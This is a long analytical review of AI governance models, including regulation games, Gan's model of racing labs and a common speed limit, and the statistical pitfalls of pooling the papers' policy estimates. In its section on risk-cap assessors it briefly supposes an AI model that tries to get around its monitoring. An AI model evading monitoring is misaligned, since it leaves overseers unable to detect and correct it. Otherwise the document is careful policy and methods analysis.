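*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) added users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system. Developers choose whether to follow the rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. Regulators receive funding only if users adopt the system. Users gain from a safe system, but gain less or suffer a loss from an unsafe one.

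In the basic version of the model, users can't tell a good regulator from a bad one, so a regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, and it saves money by not enforcing them. Developers then ignore the rules, however severe the penalty would be. Users still adopt the system if an unsafe one is better than none, and otherwise they reject it.

Paying regulators to catch offenders helps only partly. Suppose that x is the share of users who adopt, y is the share of developers who follow the rules, and the reward exceeds the cost of punishing an offender by d. Enforcement pays if

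x(1 − y)d > c_R

where c_R is the cost of enforcing. As more developers comply, y approaches 1 and the left side approaches zero. Regulators then stop enforcing, developers stop complying, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. The model can repeat this cycle indefinitely. The bounty in the regulatory market has the same weakness, although there it leads to no enforcement at all.

The outcome is more stable if users adopt only when the regulator has a good reputation, which makes the regulator's funding depend on doing its job. When all users behave this way and all developers comply, the regulator gains from enforcing as long as its funding exceeds the cost. In the paper's examples, where funding is 4, an enforcement cost of 0.5 leads to widespread trust, safe development and effective regulation, while a cost of 5 leads to failure. At the higher cost, users' caution can also reduce adoption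 of unsafe systems that would still have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for advanced AI because evaluators need expensive computing hardware and compete with AI companies for skilled staff. Another team later gave a similar game to language-model agents.

The sanctions, pledges and audits in this family all work in the dilemma zone under some conditions, but the papers do not provide independent evidence that the zone exists. Each paper either takes the zone from the original game or builds a new game with a similar conflict between private and shared interests. Their agreement that regulation can help mostly reflects that common starting point. The papers do add reasons why a particular policy might fail, such as a bounty that disappears once audits succeed.

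### A shared limit on speed

Gan's model of three racing labs includes a policy that the race game lacks, a rule that sets one pace for every lab. In the model, this rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 percent because a single lab would judge another month of delay differently than the industry as a whole would.

A lab's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs, where H is the industry's total hazard. The second discounts the value of a later arrival, where T is the lab's arrival date in months and r is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. The last factor is the value the lab expects to own at the end. The lab has a probability p of winning a commercial prize, Π, and keeps other business worth B whether or not it wins. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value.

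Arriving early raises p. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab with a year's lead over each of two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Suppose one more month of delay would lower the industry's total hazard by V if all three labs waited. If only one lab waits, hazard falls by V/3, because each lab's development produces a third of the hazard. That lab loses 0.25 percent through discounting and another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning the prize, so it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V is at least about 8.3 percent. If a common rule makes all three labs wait, hazard falls by the full V and no lab's odds of winning worsen, so the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 percent.

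V is high when labs are moving fast and falls as they slow down. Racing labs therefore stop slowing while another month would still prevent a lot of danger, and a common rule continues until the benefit is almost gone. Gan also calculates what would happen if only one of the two causes of racing disappeared:

| Case | V at which labs stop slowing (percent a month) | Compute share for research (percent) | Duration (months) | Risk of catastrophe (percent) |
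|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Each lab counts all the hazard its research adds | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Speed does not help win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 5.8 |

The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's own. The common rule cuts the research share more than 800-fold but makes the period less than four times as long, because compute keeps growing during the delay and research speed depends on the square root of research compute. For example, halving the share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22.

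Gan attributes 65 percent of the excess risk to competition for the prize. This is an average, because the share in the table depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all of the hazard that their research adds, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33 to 5.8 percent, or 39 percent of the gap. The shares differ because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will accept much more risk for the same improvement in its odds of winning.

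Gan calibrated κ, which sets how strongly the contest rewards speed, without data on real contests, and the projected risk is sensitive to it. If the contest rewards speed half as strongly, racing labs use 8 percent of their compute for research and face a 49 percent risk. If it rewards speed twice as strongly, they use as much as they can and the risk reaches 81 percent. The number of labs affects the risk about as much, with two labs facing a 53 percent risk and four or five facing 81 percent. A policy effect measured against the racing baseline would therefore also change, even though the risk under the common rule stays at about 5.8 percent.

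The common rule also may not set the best pace for society, because the joint payoff it maximizes leaves out customers' gains from better AI and most of what other people would lose in a catastrophe. Counting those gains would favour a faster pace, and counting those losses would favour a slower one. A real agreement would face legal questions too, since competition law restricts how far rival companies may coordinate.

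### One lab's restraint and open research

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the rule's research share of 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A joint voluntary pledge to keep to the rule's pace would not last in Gan's model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

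Voluntary commitments do succeed in the race game, but developers there face sanctions that slow them down if they break their word, while Gan's labs face no penalty. Together, the models suggest that a voluntary pledge could work if labs can choose whether to join but are penalised for breaking it. Gan does not test such a pledge, so this is only a hypothesis about what his model would show.

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows labs to the common pace, in which every lab publishes all its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and because each lab's research would advance all three, each would take into account the full danger of moving faster. Delaying or withholding any research would restore some of the competition. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings, and Gan's model leaves them out, so the result doesn't show that open research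 would reduce risk in practice.

### If full speed is less dangerous

Assuming a lower danger changes both the explanation for racing and the size of the effect. In Gan's calibration with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, racing labs stop slowing when another month would still reduce total hazard by 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the common rule's limit of 0.25 percent, compared with 33 times in the main calibration.

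Removing the contest now has a smaller effect. Labs would still put 5.2 percent of their compute into research, compared with 0.33 percent in the main case. The contest explains 69 percent of the excess risk if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, or 44 percent on average. Most of the excess risk then comes from labs not counting all the danger they create. A policy aimed only at commercial competition, such as one that made a head start less valuable, would look much better under the first assumption than under the second.

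If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, labs in Gan's model would devote more than half their compute to research even if speed brought no advantage in the race. No positive reward for speed can then reproduce the assumed 50 percent share, so the model no longer supports his account of the race. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of risk are 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, which he expects to be more dangerous, so they don't directly contradict his inputs, but they do fall below the 12 percent threshold.

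The length of the takeoff period affects the main comparison less. If it lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75 to 4 percent. For periods shorter than about 13 months, Gan again finds no value of κ that makes labs settle on a 50 percent research share. If κ stays at 0.075 in those cases, labs race even faster and use all the available compute.

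### The White House Accord

Gan concludes from the same payoffs that the White House Accord would not slow development. The accord asks each company to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. It includes no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each lab gains as much from moving faster as it did before.

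Audits could still reduce risk by leading companies to do more safety research. Gan represents this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25 percent gain in productivity would lower the risk to 63 percent if labs kept their original pace, but they would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

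The first of these responses is probably too strong. Labs that spend 25 percent of their compute on safety and 75 percent on research have none left to serve customers. In the model they accept this because serving customers adds nothing to their payoff. Real companies need the revenue, so they might speed up less and gain more safety from the audits than Gan projects.

The conclusion that the accord will not slow development also depends on the assumption that audits do not affect speed. An auditor who could delay a training run until a company fixed a safety problem would in effect impose a speed limit, even if no rule mentioned speed. The accord does not give auditors that power, but a company's own board committee might act on the auditors' findings. Gan does not model how well the audits or the committees would work.

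## Can the published numbers be averaged?

Averaging the published policy effects would not currently produce a meaningful estimate. The models measure different outcomes, their standard errors do not reflect how much evidence the models rest on, and several models share equations and inputs. Climate scientists have partial remedies for the last problem. An analyst could sensibly average one pair of AI projections, but both estimate the number of AI models above a compute threshold rather than the threshold's effects.

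### Putting the results on one scale

An analyst could try to convert every result into a probability of catastrophe, since lowering that probability is a main reason for several of the policies. Counts are the hardest results to convert. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 81 AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. That count is the same with and without the policy, so the analyst would have to supply the entire estimate of the policy's effect on the probability of catastrophe.

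Suppose that each of the 81 models adds a hazard h, and that the legal duties remove a fraction r of it. If hazards add up as they do in Gan's model, the duties lower the probability of catastrophe by

e^(−81h(1 − r)) − e^(−81h)

Neither h nor r comes from the projection, and four plausible-looking guesses give very different answers:

| Hazard per model | Effect if duties remove 10 percent | Effect if duties remove 50 percent |
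|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.75 points | 3.8 points |
| 1 percent | 3.8 points | 22 points |

The projection's own uncertainty matters much less than the guesses in the table, which produce a thirtyfold range of effects. With a hazard of 0.1 percent and duties that remove half of it, the 90 percent interval for the number of models, 45 to 148, gives effects from 2.2 to 6.6 points, a threefold range.

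Even the count of 81 models would need adjusting. It would fall if image and video generators don't qualify as general-purpose models under the EU's act, and rise if the rules also cover companies that modify an existing model. The formula also treats the 81 models as separate dangers, although several might be versions of one developer's system with the same flaw.

The race game's main outcome, the frequency of safe play, needs a different set of assumptions. Let f be the share of time in which UNSAFE dominates the population in the 2019 game of Han and colleagues. The disaster probability, p_r, covers only an unsafe developer's own losses. An extension spreads the loss among the developers in the race, but not to people outside it. The analyst needs a further number, q, for the chance that a developer's setback is also a catastrophe for everyone else. With n developers whose setbacks are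 independent, the probability of catastrophe in one race is

f × [1 − (1 − p_r × q)^n]

In an example with three developers and a disaster probability of 60 percent, an invented policy cuts f from 90 to 20 percent. If every setback is a catastrophe, the policy lowers the risk from 84 to 19 percent, an effect of about 66 points. If one setback in a hundred is a catastrophe, it lowers the risk from 1.6 to 0.4 percent, an effect of 1.3 points. The analyst must also decide how long a race lasts, because the game's rounds have no dates attached.

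The disaster probability, p_r, causes another problem because Han and colleagues treat it as a free parameter and developers in the game respond to it. In the short race described earlier, unsafe play dominates when p_r is 60 percent and safe play dominates when it is 90 percent. The converted risk would therefore be high in the first case and low in the second, even though unsafe work is more dangerous in the second. An analyst who misjudged p_r could mistake one case for the other. The definition also varies between papers. In the 2019 game, a developer's disaster probability rises with how often that developer skips precautions, but in Han and colleagues' 2020 version it depends on how often the winning team skipped them.

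Gan's results are already probabilities of catastrophe, but they assume that AI has automated machine-learning engineering. Under that assumption, his common rule on research speed lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. To estimate the effect over the next ten years, an analyst would have to multiply that figure by the chance that the takeoff period Gan models occurs in that time. If that chance were 30 percent, the effect would be about 21 points. Gan also stops counting hazard when the takeoff period ends, so a model that included later dangers would measure a different quantity, even if it were also called the probability of catastrophe.

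Estimates in the same units may not share a baseline either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a policy in which a lab spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, the lab can keep to that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent under this policy and 75 percent at full speed, but the 67-point difference understates the policy's effect because the 8 percent assumes that safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as in the full-speed case. Gan's paper on racing labs uses the same equations and puts the full-speed risk at 86 percent when safety research is 0.75 times as productive. If both cases assumed 0.69, the effect would be at least 77 points.

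Under the same policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Gan reports that loss beside the risk but does not convert one into the other, so the two outcomes are not on a common scale even within one author's model.

When trials of a depression treatment use different questionnaires, medical researchers standardize the results by dividing each effect by the standard deviation across patients. This works because the questionnaires all measure depression. It would not work for a count of AI models and a probability of catastrophe, which are different quantities. Dividing by the standard deviation is also a problem because the spread across a simulation's runs depends on how much randomness the modeller put in. An effect of 40 equals four standard deviations if the standard deviation across runs is 10, but 40 if it is 1.

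Averaging can mislead even within one simulation. Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when the people who run AI benchmarks keep the test questions and scoring weights secret. They measured the gap between an AI model's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matches best. In runs where language models made the developers' decisions, secrecy shrank the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, and it widened the gap on those three in all ten runs. Dave and colleagues point out that one average across benchmarks would hide this split. The split also depends on whose satisfaction is measured, since the effect reverses on four of the 13 benchmarks when only the consumers who care most about safety are counted.

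Many modellers would object to averaging the numbers even if the units matched. Gan calls his numbers a scenario. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as "a laboratory, not a crystal ball", meant to show which pathways carry an effect and not how large it will be. If each number is the result of a particular scenario, the average of two corresponds to a third scenario that nobody has specified.

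### Standard errors that depend on the number of runs

Suppose that two models did measure the same policy effect on the same scale. In an invented example, the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 in both models. Model A gives an average effect of 40 over 100 runs, and model B gives 5 over 10,000 runs. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

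- Model A: 10/√100 = 1, so its fixed-effect weight is 1/1² = 1.
- Model B: 10/√10,000 = 0.1, so its weight is 1/0.1² = 100.

The pooled effect is (1 × 40 + 100 × 5)/101, or about 5.3, with a standard error of 0.1. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5.2 to 5.5 and contains neither model's result. Increasing model A's runs to a million would raise its weight to 10,000 and the pooled effect to 39.7, without adding any evidence about AI policy.

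Real run counts also reflect how much computing each run takes. For each condition, Dave and colleagues ran their simulation 50 times with simple decision rules, ten times with one language model making the decisions, and three times with each of two others. If all the runs varied equally, a fixed-effect average would give the rule-based result five times the weight of the ten-run result and about 17 times the weight of either three-run result, because simple rules take less computing to run. In one small comparison, market concentration moved in opposite directions under rules and under language models, so this weighting could determine the direction of the average, which would mostly follow the rule-based result.

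The formula fails for models without random sampling. Gan solves equations, and Han and colleagues calculate long-run frequencies directly. Their results have a standard error of zero, so the weight, 1/0², is undefined. Treating it as infinite would make one such model outweigh any number of simulations.

A random-effects model avoids these absurd weights by adding τ², the variance between the models' effects, to each squared standard error. In the example, a common method estimates τ² at 612, so the weights are 1/613 for model A and about 1/612 for model B. Because these are almost equal, the pooled effect is 22.5, the plain mean of 40 and 5, and more runs would barely change it.

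The standard error is now 17.5, which at least shows that the models' results differ. But a random-effects average estimates the mean of a population from which the studies are a sample. Medical researchers can describe such a population, for example as the hospitals where doctors might use a drug. The published AI policy models were not sampled from a population of possible models. They exist because particular researchers found certain assumptions interesting or easy to work with.

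The result therefore depends on how many versions of each model are published. If ten teams publish versions of model B that all give 5, and one team publishes model A, the plain mean falls from 22.5 to 8.2. Its standard error falls from 17.5 to 3.2, as if the ten versions were ten new pieces of evidence.

Varying the inputs would give a better measure of uncertainty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* draws growth rates and other inputs at random from assumed ranges, so extra draws smooth its intervals but don't narrow them. But the forecasters still choose the ranges. For example, the largest AI model's share of a year's training compute was about 78 percent in 2018, 46 percent in 2020 and 15 percent in 2022. The forecasters set the 2018 figure aside as an outlier, considered a range of 10 to 50 percent, and then lowered the bottom to 5 percent because low values strongly affect the results.

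Weights based on such intervals would give more influence to teams that assume less uncertainty. If two teams make the same central projection, but one assumes input ranges that produce an interval half as wide, that team's result would count four times as much.

An analyst can average over inputs more openly by stating how likely each one is. For example, someone who considers Gan's two calibrations equally likely and accepts the rest of the model can average their effects of 69 and 21 points and expect his common rule to reduce risk by 45 points. The weights in that average are beliefs about danger, which other people can see and dispute.

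### How many studies are there?

The ten versions of model B show what happens when an analyst counts related studies as separate ones. Gan's papers are a real case. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same takeoff model as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and the paper on racing labs. Each paper studies a different policy:

| Paper | Policy | Risk at full speed (percent) | Risk with the policy (percent) |
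|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's paper on racing labs | A common limit on every lab's research share | 75 | 5.8 |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | A year of safety research before development resumes | 75 | 8, with less productive safety research |
| *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* | More safety research, mostly early on, with compute taken from customers | 75 | 51 |

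The last policy doesn't affect capability research and may reduce the AI services customers receive during the takeoff period by up to 11.5 percent. The reductions in the table are about 69, 67 and 24 points, and their mean, 53 points, isn't the effect of any of the three policies.

All three papers take the 75 percent from the same worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by AI Futures Project. The group developed the post's proposals in "the better part of a week". It says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard AI will be to make safe, then gives numbers "for the sake of example".

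Gan turns another figure from the example, a 40 percent risk if the government caps each company's assessed risk, into a measure of how productive safety research is. He assumes that the cap works like a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which safety research continues and compute doesn't grow. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. The pause itself adds 0.018. If safety research reduces later hazard at a rate of σ a month, then

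0.018 + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

and σ is about 0.086. Each month of safety research therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The three papers use this rate to the same six decimal places, so an error in the illustrative 40 percent would affect all of them. If the example had put the figure at 50 percent, Gan's racing model could not have reproduced the research share that he assumes for competing labs, because that calibration fails above about 49 percent.

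The papers also share assumptions that Gan supplied himself. Besides the six-month doubling of compute, all of them assume that half of the full-speed hazard comes from operating AI models and half from advancing to stronger ones, and that three-quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability range.

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of extra studies. Suppose that k results have the same error variance, v, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n independent results would have a variance of v/n. The two are equal when

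n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This n is the effective number of studies. Three studies with a correlation of 0.8 between them count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent studies. A fourth with the same correlation, such as Gan's paper on agreements between countries, would raise the number only to 1.18. More studies like these could never raise it above 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The correlation of 0.8 is an illustration. It would mean that shared inputs and equations account for four-fifths of the variance in the papers' errors, but nobody has measured that share. An analyst could roughly estimate it by changing the shared inputs in all the papers' models together, then changing each paper's own assumptions separately, and comparing how much the results change. This would miss errors in equations that all the papers share.

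The race-game literature has that last kind of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the payoffs of the 2019 game but drops its assumption that any developer is equally likely to compete with any other. These papers try many values of p_r rather than borrowing one disputed estimate, but they all assume that careful development is slower than careless development, and they would all be wrong if it were just as fast. Counting authors would not reveal this dependence, and counting shared numbers would miss much of it.

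### How climate scientists weight related models

Climate scientists have faced the same difficulty for longer and with better data. Research centres around the world contribute simulations to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its sixth phase, CMIP6. Some of these models are closely related, so a plain average gives too much weight to large groups of related models.

One way to find relatives is to compare what the models produce. Researchers measure how far apart each pair of models is, for example in their simulated patterns of past temperature and rainfall, and put the results in an inter-model distance matrix. Pairs that are unusually close probably share parts or assumptions. The models then lose weight for having near neighbours. In a simple version, the weight of model i is

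w_i = skill_i/(1 + Σ similarity_ij)

where the sum covers all the other models and similarity runs from 0 for unrelated models to 1 for copies. Three copies of one model would each get a third of the weight of an unrelated model of equal skill, so the family would count once. If the similarity is 0.8, each of the three gets 1/2.6 and the family's total is 1.15, the same as the effective number of studies above. Beside one unrelated model, the family would have 54 percent of the weight instead of 75 percent.

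*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes several versions of such a formula. One weights models only by skill, measured by how closely they reproduce the past climate. Another adds the penalty for similar simulations of the past, and a third also penalises similar projections of the future. These choices matter because some CMIP6 models may simulate too much warming in response to carbon dioxide. An earlier approach left out the models that researchers judged extreme and weighted the rest equally.

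The 2026 study replaces that judgement with a statistical test, weighting the CMIP6 models by how well they predict observations that were not used to fit them (out-of-sample validation). In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observed data. If two models have equal prior probabilities and one assigned the observations three times the probability that the other did, their weights are 75 and 25 percent. The worse a model predicts, the less weight it gets, so nobody has to decide what counts as "extreme".

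*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that climate scientists still usually treat every model as equally plausible, a practice often called "model democracy", despite growing evidence that equal weights are not the best choice. Weighting models by performance and independence has shown promise for specific uses. The most recent major report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used observations to constrain its ranges for global temperature, ocean heat and sea-level rise. Rainfall, atmospheric circulation and extreme weather are still difficult to constrain robustly, and scientists have not agreed on how to use observations of the present climate to constrain projections more broadly.

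Two models may give similar projections because one reuses the other's code or because both are accurate. A penalty for similar projections treats these cases alike, so it may reduce the influence of accurate models. Knowing the models' history helps to tell the cases apart.

AI policy researchers could already weight models by independence, as these methods do. Gan states where his inputs come from, and the race-game papers cite the game they extend, so an analyst could group models that share a source and give each group equal weight. Weighting by skill isn't possible for most AI results. Climate models must reproduce more than a century of measured temperatures, but there is no record of takeoff periods with and without a common speed limit.

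### When averaging does work

Forecasters have a good argument for averaging anyway. In economics and weather prediction, an equal-weight average of several models is often more accurate than most of the models in it, even when they share data and nobody knows which is best. Equal weights can also outperform carefully estimated ones, because weights estimated from a short record partly reflect noise. On this view, an analyst who refuses to average will end up relying on one favourite model, which is usually less accurate.

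Part of the reply is a matter of algebra. For any set of forecasts of one quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose one team forecasts that 60 AI models will be above a threshold, another forecasts 100, and the true number is 85. Their errors are 25 and 15, so their average squared error is 425. The mean forecast, 80, is off by 5, so its squared error is 25. The difference, 400, is the variance of the forecasts, which each lie 20 from their mean. The more the forecasts differ, the larger this improvement. The mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the average for the individual forecasts, but the best individual forecast may still be more accurate than the mean.

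The algebra requires all the forecasts to estimate the same true value. The two published projections of the number of AI models above 10²⁶ FLOP come close to meeting this condition. An analyst who confirmed that their dates and definitions match could average their figures for about the start of 2028, 47 and 80, to get about 64. Anyone could check the average against Epoch AI's database in 2028, but averaging wouldn't remove errors from that database that affect both projections.

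A good score would support the forecasts but not any claim about the threshold's effect. A projection could match the 2028 count exactly and still be wrong about the number of models that developers would have built without the threshold, especially if some developers change their plans to avoid it.

The AI Futures Project's own proposal involves averaging probabilities. Under its risk cap, several outside assessors would each estimate the risk that a given company creates over a given future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. Unlike the published models' estimates, these would share a common outcome, because all the assessors would answer the same question about the same company. The AI Futures Project does not say how to set the weights, except that they should be the same for every company.

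A track record could not settle those weights in the usual way because, as the post notes, checking afterwards is no use when a single failure is irreversible. The government could score assessors on less serious events that do happen, such as whether a new AI model turns out more capable than its developer expected or tries to get around its monitoring. That would show who forecasts such events well, but someone would still have to judge how far the skill extends to catastrophes.

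## What happens to estimates when firms and regulators adapt?

A policy can change the behaviour it regulates, but many simulation models, which modellers call static, leave that change out. "Static" can also describe a model with no time path, but a model with a time path is not necessarily adaptive. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects year by year to 2028, but the developers in its projection build the same AI models whether or not a threshold exists. In Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model of safety standards, which has no time path, both companies change their investments when the standard changes.

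Evolutionary game models let players adapt only by switching among a fixed set of strategies. In the race game, developers copy whoever earns more, so the mix of safe and unsafe strategies changes after a policy, but the payoffs stay the same. A developer can't find a new way to look safe while cutting corners, because the game contains no such strategy.

If several models leave out the same response by firms or regulators, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them will not remove the error. Technology and the law also change, so studies of the same rule at different times may describe different policies.

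### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised how economists used large statistical models of the economy. They fitted equations for spending, investment and wages to past data, then reran the model with a different policy. Lucas objected that the equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy, and that people would decide differently under a new one. He concluded that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about a new policy's effects, however well the same models forecast the next few months.

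His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers see the price of their own product rise and can't tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They produce more only if the rise is bigger than the inflation they expected:

output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2 percent inflation. In a year with 4 percent inflation, output is 1 percent above trend. Permanent inflation of 6 percent would not raise output once people expected it, but an economist who fitted a line to years when people expected 2 percent might conclude that it would keep output 2 percent above trend.

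The slope, s, also depends on policy. In Lucas's model it is proportional to R/(R + G), where R is the variance of prices between markets and G is the variance of unexpected general inflation. If R is 3 and a new policy raises G from 1 to 3, the fraction falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because sellers learn that a higher price is weaker evidence of demand for their own product.

The same reasoning applies to any policy. Let the outcome of policy p be f(p, b(p)), where b(p) is how people behave under that policy. A static model uses b(p₀), their behaviour under the baseline policy p₀, so its error is

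f(p, b(p₀)) − f(p, b(p))

In Gan's model of racing labs, both terms are known. If audits make safety research more productive, the estimate from a static model would be a 12-point fall in the risk of catastrophe, but the fall in Gan's model is 9 points because the labs respond by speeding up. A static model can also underestimate the benefit. When one of Gan's labs slows down alone, its rivals slow down somewhat too, and a static model would leave out that extra benefit.

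One answer to Lucas is to model how people form expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* does this for two existing models of the US economy, letting expectations respond to different rates of money growth. Gan and the race-game modellers similarly derive behaviour from payoffs instead of past data. This avoids Lucas's objection only if the payoffs are right and do not change with the policy.

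Governments also respond to events. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that the approach of Lucas and Thomas Sargent is subject to Lucas's own critique, and proposes modelling policy itself as a choice. In AI governance, a researcher would then have to explain both why a regulator adopts a threshold and what happens afterwards.

The Lucas critique implies that behaviour will change when policy does, but it does not give the size of the change. Keynesian economists later doubted that the critique explained the rise in inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and they tried to test how much policy changes had altered behaviour. AI policy researchers cannot yet run many such tests, because few binding rules have been in force for long.

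### Why pooling does not remove the error

An invented example shows what happens when several static models share an error. Developers plan 100 training runs above a threshold, each adding one unit of hazard. Legal duties would halve the hazard from every covered run, so a static model estimates a reduction of 50 units.

Suppose that 25 developers instead shrink their runs to stay just below the threshold, and that each smaller run is 10 percent less hazardous. The remaining hazard is 75 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.9, or 60 units. The true reduction is 40 units, so the static model overstates it by 10.

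Now suppose that 16 teams build static models. Each model overstates the effect by 10 and has an independent error from its other assumptions, with a standard deviation of 4. Averaging the 16 results reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 4/√16, or 1, but leaves the overstatement of 10 unchanged. If the pooled estimate is 50, its 95 percent interval runs from about 48 to 52, well above the true value of 40.

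The typical (root-mean-square) error of a single model is √(10² + 4²), or 10.8, and the error of the average is √(10² + 1²), or 10.05. The 15 extra models therefore reduce the error by only about 7 percent, while making the estimate look much more precise.

A random-effects analysis would not reveal the problem, because τ² measures differences between models and all 16 share this mistake. If eight of the models allowed for adaptation correctly, the two groups would visibly disagree, but a plain average of all 16 would still overstate the effect by 5. An analyst who knew why the groups disagreed would get a better estimate by leaving out the static models.

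### A fixed threshold changes its meaning

Algorithmic progress can change the effect of a compute threshold even if no developer tries to avoid the threshold. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP after two years achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If it rises sixfold a year, the same run achieves what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A 2023 study and a 2025 study of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold describe different policies, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. To cover models of the same capability as in 2023, the threshold in 2025 would have to be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if that compute falls threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if it falls sixfold.

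The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 AI models a capability score, C, on a single scale. They then related the scores to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute required for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

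That figure is very uncertain because the team had enough data on only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues report a full range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40.

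The uncertainty compounds over time, so a yearly factor between 1 and 50 becomes a total factor between 1 and 2,500 after two years. An analyst could convert all studies to one year's technology before pooling them, but the choice of conversion factor might affect the pooled estimate more than anything in the studies.

Efficiency may not improve by a single factor. Ho and colleagues assume that it improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they lack the data to test this. An older study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), shows how much the estimated rate can depend on the accuracy level chosen. The compute required to reach 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months, which is about a threefold gain a year. For 88 percent accuracy, the estimated halving time was 0.67 months, a rate that would be implausible if sustained for a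 year. The paper uses this contrast to criticise estimates tied to one level of performance.

Regulators could define a threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods as economists adjust prices for inflation. A rule might cover models that match what 10²⁵ FLOP achieved in 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and any calculation must start from a measure of performance. The adjustment would also not account for new safeguards, which might make a given capability less dangerous.

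Even within one year, two studies can count compute differently. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, so a projection based on the usual estimates could leave out some models the law covers. Methods that developers apply after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, often with little extra compute.

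### The law changes too

Governments have changed the rules while researchers were studying them. The EU act allows the European Commission to raise or lower its 10²⁵ threshold, and states that the figure should keep up with algorithmic improvements. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, only since August 2026. A model of the act that omits penalties therefore fits the first year of these duties better than the second.

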